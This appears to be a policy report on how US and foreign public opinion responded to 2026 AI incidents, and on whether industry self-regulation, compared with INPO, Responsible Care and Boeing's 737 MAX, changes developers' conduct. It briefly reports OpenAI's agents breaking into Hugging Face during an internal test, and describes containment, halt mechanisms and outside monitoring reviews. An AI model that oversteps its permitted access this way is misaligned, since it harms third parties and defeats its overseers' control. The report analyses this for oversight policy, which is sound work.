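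| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and the news of the German wiki |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | Almost nothing that the public knew about |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | News of the wiki, Jacob Coxon's resignation, developers' calls for a slowdown |
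| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator) | 51%, September 2026 | 45%, October 2026 | OpenAI's disclosures about government websites, President Trump's AI summit |

Quinnipiac University Poll's question about whether AI will do more harm than good is the most useful because Quinnipiac asked it before and after the break-in. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. By then the share expecting more harm than good had already risen 11 points in less than a year. Quinnipiac asked again for a release of 30 September, under the same title, and described the result as "little changed".

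The incidents may still have had an effect. When two polls each have a margin of error of 3.3 points, the margin for the difference between them is about √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points. If the September sample was about as precise as the March one, the real change could have been anything from a fall of roughly seven points to a rise of roughly three. Quinnipiac's figures are therefore compatible with a small rise in pessimism, but not with a collapse in opinion of AI.

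Reuters/Ipsos found the opposite movement. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults polled online over four days ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. But the rise since August was three points, which equals the margin of error for a single poll and is smaller than the margin of about 4.2 points for a difference between two polls. The August poll also came after the break-in, so the rise, if it is real, is better evidence of a reaction to events in September than to events in July. Within about two weeks in September, the public learned about the wiki, Coxon quit Anthropic, and the heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown.

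The largest shift was in the developers' favour. In a poll on 1–5 October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Republicans account for much of this. Their views were 55% favourable and 38% unfavourable in December 2025, 47% and 48% in September, and 54% and 39% in October. This looks like a dip of a few weeks, perhaps because the reaction to September's bad news faded. Republicans may also have followed their president, who hosted AI executives at the White House in late September and argued that companies should "self-regulate", or the September sample may have been unusual. Navigator's figures can't separate these explanations, which is a reason for caution about any poll from that month.

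Gallup's yearly survey measures trust more directly, although its question is about businesses in general, not AI developers. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. A year-to-year comparison can't isolate the effect of a particular incident because it reflects everything that happened in those twelve months, including a sharp rise in worries about jobs among adults under 30.

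### Did the incidents destroy trust?

Several polls from the autumn could be cited as evidence that public opinion moved. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presents the results of YouGov's survey of Americans for *The Economist* on 18–21 September.

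The 15-point gap between Quinnipiac's 74% and Pew's 59% from February does not show that distrust rose, because the polls used different methods and asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general in the leaders of AI companies, while Pew asked about confidence that US companies would act responsibly. People often think worse of executives than of the firms that make products they like, and the difference in wording could account for the whole gap. In October, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", as reported in Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This is weak evidence of a response to events, since 63% had already said "too quickly" in February, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Those questions also differ a little, so the similar results don't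 prove that opinion was stable either.

The evidence better supports the rival view that trust was already low. Majorities had little confidence in the companies in 2024, and the largest rises in pessimism about AI came in 2023 and between April 2025 and March 2026. But low trust can still fall further. About a quarter of Americans had at least some trust in AI companies' leaders in September, and nobody knows whether that share was a third in June. Quinnipiac's repeated question would also miss a change in people who thought far worse of OpenAI after July but still expected ChatGPT to do more good than harm in daily life. Nobody has shown that the incidents destroyed trust, and the evidence makes it unlikely that they caused a large, lasting fall in opinion of AI as a whole. A smaller fall in trust in the developers remains quite possible.

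The effect may be modest, partly because many people know very little about the companies. In Navigator's October poll, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More people viewed each man unfavorably than favorably, by 22% to 13% for Altman and 12% to 6% for Amodei. People who have never heard of either man have probably not followed the chronology of the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents also did not involve what people fear most. When a Quinnipiac poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

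Many people who dislike AI companies still use their products. Navigator found that 56% of Americans used AI at least weekly in October, seven points more than in December. Among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% used it that often. Like the shop customers in Baier's example, they rely on the companies without much trust. Low trust in a poll may therefore harm a developer less than one would expect.

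Most of these questions treat AI companies as a group, so they cannot show whether Anthropic lost trust because of what OpenAI's agents did, as firms often do when a rival has an accident. They were also asked too early to capture any reaction to Anthropic's own disclosures of 9 October. The best way to find out would be to return to a panel like Annenberg's with a question about developers and ask it regularly, so that there is a baseline before the next incident.

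### Distrust of companies, support for rules and trust in government

People combine these attitudes in different ways, although commentators often treat them as one. Someone can trust a developer and still want inspectors, just as most people who trust their airline would not like it to certify its own aircraft. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September, and 55% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

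Support for rules was already high before July. In Verasight's June poll, 89% supported making companies publish safety test results, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. In September, 86% of people in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards for AI developers, even though the question said the standards might slow development. Support started so high that a safety failure could not have raised it much. These answers are easy to give, though. Respondents who supported independent review did not have to say who should do it, what it should cost or which products they would give up in the meantime.

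Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. In September, 30% of respondents told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, also reported that most Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Trust in government is weak too. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In CBS's May poll, 67% thought government policy would probably or certainly not make sure that people use AI appropriately. Much of this distrust seems partisan. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, low confidence in the government's ability to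 regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. But neither party has most people's trust on AI. In Navigator's poll, 32% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure, compared with only 20% who trusted neither or were unsure on immigration.

More people still choose the government than AI companies to judge safety. In a Verasight poll, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it and AI companies disagree about safety, 16% said the companies should, and 35% were not sure. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% the company, while 56% did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. People can doubt that the government will regulate well and still prefer it to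 a company judging its own product. Doubts about both may also help explain why independent review is so popular, since the phrase suggests a reviewer who is neither a politician nor a company employee.

More than half of the people in Verasight's poll were not sure whom they trusted on a concrete case, although almost all of them had a view on regulation in general. An ordinary poll cannot measure what people would say if they had time to learn about the question and debate it.

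### Opinion outside the United States

Most of the evidence from other countries either measures opinion only once or predates July 2026. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that about three in five people in Britain had a negative opinion of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. Without an earlier poll that used the same wording, nobody can say how much of the British dislike of AI companies was new.

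According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. American results may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond to a developer's failure. People who trust a regulator more may be quicker to demand that it step in, or they may be calmer because they assume it already has.

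### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear power has a much longer polling record and much worse accidents. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The accident released little radiation, but officials gave confused and conflicting accounts for several days, and many thousands of people left the area. CBS News asked Americans before the accident and for decades afterwards whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

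| Date | Approved of building more nuclear plants | Most recent accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% | None of comparable fame |
| April 1979 | 46% | Three Mile Island, days or weeks earlier |
| 1986 | 34% | Chernobyl, days or weeks earlier |
| 2008 | 57% | Chernobyl, 22 years earlier |
| March 2011 | 43% | Fukushima, days earlier |

The 23-point fall was far larger than any change in the AI polls of 2026, and approval was still below its 1977 level three decades later. The accident was not the only cause. The two polls were nearly two years apart, and support had started to slip before the accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in American cinemas 12 days before the accident. Rising construction costs gave people another reason to lose interest in nuclear power in the early 1980s. The much deadlier accident at Chernobyl then made it impossible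 to know when, or whether, opinion would have recovered from Three Mile Island alone.

Poll results after the Fukushima accident varied with the question and the date. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. CBS then found American approval of new plants 14 points lower than in 2008. Gallup asks a milder question, whether people favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. A few days before the disaster 57% were in favour, and a year later the figure was the same. The obvious interpretation is that the accident frightened Americans for a while and the effect wore off within a year, though the questions differ too much to be sure. By 2016 Gallup's figure had fallen to 44% without a new accident, and Gallup suggested that cheap oil and gas had made nuclear power seem less necessary. In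 2025 it was 61%.

*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures before and after the Fukushima accident* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys in Britain and Japan. It found that British attitudes to nuclear power barely changed after the accident, while Japanese people became less willing to accept nuclear power and lost trust in its regulation. A WIN-Gallup poll taken soon after the accident reported that support across 47 countries had fallen from 57% to 49%, but the pollsters got the "before" figure by asking people to recall their earlier views, which people may misremember when they have just watched a disaster on television.

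In Japan, support for nuclear power fell slowly at first, but the drop was deep and lasting. In the spring of 2011, within weeks of the meltdowns, Pew found that 44% of Japanese people wanted their country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power. A year later it was 70%. In that time, people had learned more about the accident, including how the plant's owner, TEPCO, had neglected warnings about tsunamis and how close the company was to its regulators. Evacuees were still away from home, and the government had taken most of the country's reactors offline without the blackouts that some had feared. Any of these could have changed people's minds. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first found a majority, 51%, in favour of restarting idle reactors in February 2023, almost 12 years after the accident. The war in Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices by then, so the shift may have had little to do with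 renewed trust in the operators.

Pollsters in all these cases asked much more often about reactors than about the companies that run them, and the AI polls have the same weakness. With that caveat, the Japanese case is the one that should worry AI developers. Opinion there shifted most after the first shock had passed, as people came to see the disaster as a failure of the institutions in charge and not just of the machinery. The American polls of September and October 2026 came two or three months after the Hugging Face break-in, while investigations were still open, so they could easily be too early to show a similar shift. On the other hand, opinion in Britain stayed much the same after Fukushima, even though the accident drove well over 100,000 people from their homes. The break-in by OpenAI's agents displaced nobody and few people felt it personally, so it might well have no lasting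 effect on opinion.

### Trust in science after its failures

Scientists had a public failure of a different kind in 2015, when a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and got the original result in fewer than half of them. News media called it a replication crisis. People who learn about these failures in an experiment trust psychology less, and hearing about reforms does not restore their trust. National surveys, though, show no drop in confidence in scientists overall. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, the share of Americans with a "great deal" of confidence in the scientific community was around 40% both before and after 2015. Pew's broader measure, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, rose from 76% in 2016 to 86% in 2019.

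The most likely explanation is that most people never heard about the replication crisis. Mede and colleagues (2021), in *The "replication crisis" in the public eye*, analysed representative surveys from Germany and found that most Germans were unaware of it. When interviewers described the crisis, most respondents took replication attempts as a sign that scientists check one another's work. Supporters of the far-right party AfD were more inclined to think it showed that science cannot be trusted. Laboratory studies of apology and denial make all participants pay attention to bad news they might miss in ordinary life, which is a reason to expect AI incidents to have smaller effects than those studies suggest.

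Pew's measure of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, to 73% by the autumn of 2023, with a much steeper fall among Republicans than among Democrats. By late 2024 it had risen slightly to 76%. Scientists made mistakes in the pandemic, but people were also reacting to lockdowns, school closures and vaccine mandates, many of which politicians had ordered. Part of the fall was probably a return to normal, since the 2020 figure was unusually high and the measure had also stood at 76% in 2016.

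The MMR affair did more lasting damage to behaviour than the replication crisis did to opinion. In the mid-1990s, about 92% of two-year-olds in England had received the vaccine. After Andrew Wakefield's study, the share fell to about 80% in 2003–04, and it did not pass 90% again until 2011–12. Parents had to decide whether to vaccinate their own child, whereas hardly anyone has to make a decision based on a social psychology study. People deciding whether to give an AI agent access to their bank account or their employer's files are in a position more like the parents', and a safety failure may change their choices even when it does not change national poll results.

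## Whether self-regulation after an accident changes conduct

In 2026 polls, most Americans wanted someone other than the developers to check AI safety. The developers mostly offered to police themselves better, as companies in other dangerous industries have done after accidents. Such promises have a mixed record. American nuclear plants became safer after their operators began inspecting one another in the 1980s. Chemical companies that adopted a code of conduct after the Bhopal disaster cut their toxic emissions no faster than companies that had not adopted it. The difference seems to depend largely on whether anyone outside the company checked its work and could penalize failures.

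### The arguments for and against

Insiders know an industry's hazards better than most officials do. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling thought government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the oil industry's expertise, partly because companies pay so much more. Companies can also change their own rules within weeks, while a new law may take years. They also have a selfish reason to police one another, because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one member's accident. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes an executive at Amoco, another oil company, who complained that his firm had been doing fine "until Exxon spilled all that oil" in Alaska in 1989.

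But a shared reputation also encourages free riding, because a company that does nothing still benefits when its rivals improve the industry's name. Careless companies may be the most eager to join a voluntary scheme, because they most need the respectability, and may then do as little as possible. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats all of these problems as obstacles to self-regulation. A scheme that cannot punish anyone has no obvious way to overcome them.

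Voluntary rules can also keep government regulation away. American electric utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants and relied on a voluntary plan to manage it, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same year, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme that had let large investment banks assess their own risks, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes arise in industries that citizens and governments distrust or think unsafe. A new code may therefore be better evidence that an industry has an image problem than that it has changed its conduct.

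### The nuclear operators' institute

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told nuclear operators to set and police standards of their own. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said the accident had taught them that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concluded that INPO had transformed the industry.

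INPO's inspections are demanding. The oil spill commission reported that INPO sent a team of about 20 to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Roughly a third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant, and took another week or two to write up and review its findings. It then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

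Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 companies in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. One chief executive said this focused all the industry's leaders on whichever company was doing badly. The operators' mutual insurer added to the pressure of embarrassment by charging less for sites with top grades, and it would probably have dropped a company that left INPO.

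The operators also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to satisfy them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The case established INPO's reputation, although peer pressure alone had failed to fix the plant's problems in the more than two years before the NRC closed it.

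Rees credits this combination of peers and regulator. He calls the federal agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and notes that the industry had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. A utility could therefore tell a neighbour how to avoid an accident without losing customers to it.

The results look good. By 2011 the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and its rate of radiation accidents was about a sixth of what it had been in the 1980s. But every American operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar plants outside it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also changing its own practices at the time, as it described in a report on the ten years after the accident. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but the data cannot show how much.

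Critics doubt that either body was tough enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* takes its title from a federal official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both bodies had inspected the plant during the years the damage built up. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, which may encourage plant staff to be candid but leaves people living near a reactor with little information beyond what the regulator tells them.

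### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980.

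American members had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could in theory have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, and nobody had to verify them. After ten years, the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the rules, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

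King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories must report their emissions every year, and followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To compare different chemicals, they gave each one a weight and added up the results:

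*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that a factory released, and *w* is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that the law treats as an emergency. A pound of a highly toxic chemical like arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each factory's total with the total expected for a factory of its size in the same industry.

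Companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, as critics of voluntary schemes would predict. They also improved more slowly by this relative measure. But when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

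The programme might still have helped in ways the comparison would miss. Members had to encourage better practices among their suppliers and customers, some of whom were not members. The whole industry also improved faster after 1990 than before, and its total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. But Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Congress had created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal, and it made factories' emissions public whether or not their owners had joined the programme.

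Barnett and King asked a different question, which was whether one company's accident hurt the others. They studied 92 accidents and 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. For each day, they estimated how a company's share price would normally have moved with the stock market and subtracted that from its actual movement:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

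The values of *a* and *b* came from the company's own share price over roughly the previous year. The estimated effect of an accident was the sum of the abnormal returns over five days.

| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980–84, before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| 1985–89, after Bhopal | 1.1% |
| 1990–2000, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

Over the whole period, an average accident lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. Suppose the company had ten rivals of the same size and each lost 1.1%. Together the rivals would lose the equivalent of 11% of one company's value, so the company at fault would bear only about a ninth of the total loss. This supports both sides of the argument about self-regulation, because the rivals would have a strong reason to police the company but it would have too little reason to police itself.

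After 1989, the harm an accident did to the rest of the industry fell to almost nothing, apparently because accidents at member companies did less harm than before. Barnett and King think this was because members had opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks and coordinated their response to emergencies. They also tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no clear sign of it. But their models explain only 1–2% of the movement in share prices, and Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated with its neighbours.

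So the industry repaired much of the damage to its reputation, although its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. This is a reason to doubt that concern for reputation will keep companies careful. Some of the reassurance may have been justified, since visitors could learn about real precautions. Neither study measured whether members had fewer accidents, which people feared after Bhopal. But an AI developer could similarly restore public confidence by being open about its good practices before it had fixed the bad ones.

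Outside criticism eventually made Responsible Care stricter. *Policing Pollution*, a 1994 report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already pointed out the programme's collective action problems. By 2002 the American association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. King, citing a federal government report, later wrote that his research with Lenox had directly helped improve Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

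### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some of the manufacturers' own engineers check aircraft designs on its behalf. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this as a good way for industry and government to share experts, and it had reason to. Major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

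Seven years later the arrangement failed badly. Boeing had given the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner, software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and it persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

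A committee of the House of Representatives blamed both the company and the regulator in 2020. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software, and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement. By then, Congress had tightened the rules on delegation.

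Boeing had almost everything that is supposed to make self-regulation work: expert staff, a reputation that depended on safety, and a regulator that could ground its planes. But the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it where the dangers were, so it did not know what to ask. The closest parallel in AI is an outside investigator who sees only the records a developer selects. Boeing's conduct was also slow to change after the 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it.

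### What separates success from failure

Self-regulation has worked best when outsiders examined what a company did and a bad result meant losing money or its licence to operate. King's research similarly found that effective programmes face a threat from regulators or campaigners, judge compliance impartially and have a forum for revising their rules. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator must also be able to find things out for itself.

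A single organisation can build some of this separation internally. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created the SUBSAFE safety programme. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical office has accepted, and another office enforces the safety rules. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that the Navy had lost no submarine with SUBSAFE certification. The Navy has no competitor to beat to market, which must make such limits easier to respect.

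| | Nuclear operators under INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing and the 737 MAX | Leading AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Staff of INPO and other companies, plus federal inspectors | The company itself | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA | Mostly the developer, plus assessors it invites |
| Cost of failing | Disgrace among peers, dearer insurance, closure | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Small until the crashes, then enormous | Bad publicity, and fines in some cases |
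| Can the company leave? | Yes, but it would risk its insurance | Yes | No | Yes, except where a law applies |
| Does a regulator see the bad news? | Yes, if it is serious | Yes for emissions, because of a separate law | Boeing withheld some of it | Only some of it |

AI developers have some of the nuclear industry's advantages. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and pollsters and the public often treat them as a group, so each has reason to fear the others' mistakes. But they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and sharing a useful safety lesson may reveal how a company trains its models. Their technology also changes much faster than reactors do, which makes it harder for inspectors to define good practice, and they have no obvious counterpart to the nuclear operators' insurer.

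### Whether AI developers keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

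Some of the low scores could be unfair, because a company with excellent security might have said little about it. High scores are not very reassuring either. OpenAI had the highest score about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a company can publish everything it promised and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

Timing has caused disputes too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers agreed to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word, Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute because the scheme was voluntary.

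Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified the provisions of the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework by whether they compelled, requested or merely allowed an action. They found none that compelled OpenAI to evaluate any risk. The framework prioritizes testing for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, which in SUBSAFE's terms means that the manager responsible for the schedule may overrule the safety office. In the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

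Another provision allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. A rival's carelessness could therefore give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards, which is nearly the reverse of what happened among nuclear operators, where a careless utility came under pressure to improve.

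Coggins and colleagues are a little too harsh. They wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to lead the board committee that oversees his safety decisions, but he had left it in September 2024. The board can also reverse those decisions, not just make requests. They dismiss the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", but a statute is also only text until somebody enforces it. Their central finding still holds. A determined chief executive could override the safety staff without breaking the framework, and outsiders would have to hope that the board stopped him.

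California has since made some of these promises enforceable. Its frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, but a public finding that it had broken its own rules might do more harm. The law's reach also depends on what a developer puts in its framework. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with those requirements, covers models the company has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. It therefore may not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were taking an internal test.

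### OpenAI's changes after the break-in

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic, by contrast, argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two months later Anthropic had to disclose incidents of its own. Each company had better evidence about its rival's failures than about its own, which is an argument for letting them inspect each other.

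On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety before continuing certain training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. British regulators have required them for offshore drilling for decades. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the proposal was not yet a rule.

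The changes OpenAI announced in November were more concrete. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

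Removing internet access is a real change in conduct, and it directly addresses how the agents reached Hugging Face. The ability to stop a job within seconds helps only if someone decides to use it. In June, OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board and let the test run. It is harder to know whether the person on call would now decide differently, and whether anyone would find out.

Outsiders may now be better able to judge whether self-regulation changes a developer's conduct. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It also set rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. METR's October review had already found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The programme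 is a clear advance on the August assessment, which could not examine OpenAI's safeguards. But OpenAI still chooses the assessors and could end the programme, much as chemical companies in the 1990s could have dropped a code that became inconvenient.

### The White House accord and the laws on reporting

On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced an agreement with the heads of leading AI companies, who accepted voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, in place of new federal rules (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). The White House set deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force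 sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

These deadlines make it easier to tell whether the companies have kept their word than it was under the chemical industry's code in the 1990s. The accord also covers the main American developers together, so each has less reason to worry that caution will help a rival. But the auditors may have to begin before anyone has settled their standards, and because the accord is voluntary, a company that falls short faces no legal penalty under it.

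Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. The accord would be much stronger if someone inspected AI auditors, or if those auditors had to report serious problems to a regulator, as INPO does.

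Some reporting is already compulsory. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But its definition mainly covers physical harm, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The EU's AI Act also requires reports, and the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

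All of these reports go to officials first, so the laws help enforcement more than they inform the public. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, published figures for every large factory in the same units, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care had fallen short of expectations. Nobody could yet do a similar study of AI developers, because they do not report their incidents in comparable form or say how hard they looked for them.

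### Amodei's proposals and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to replace much of this voluntary system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

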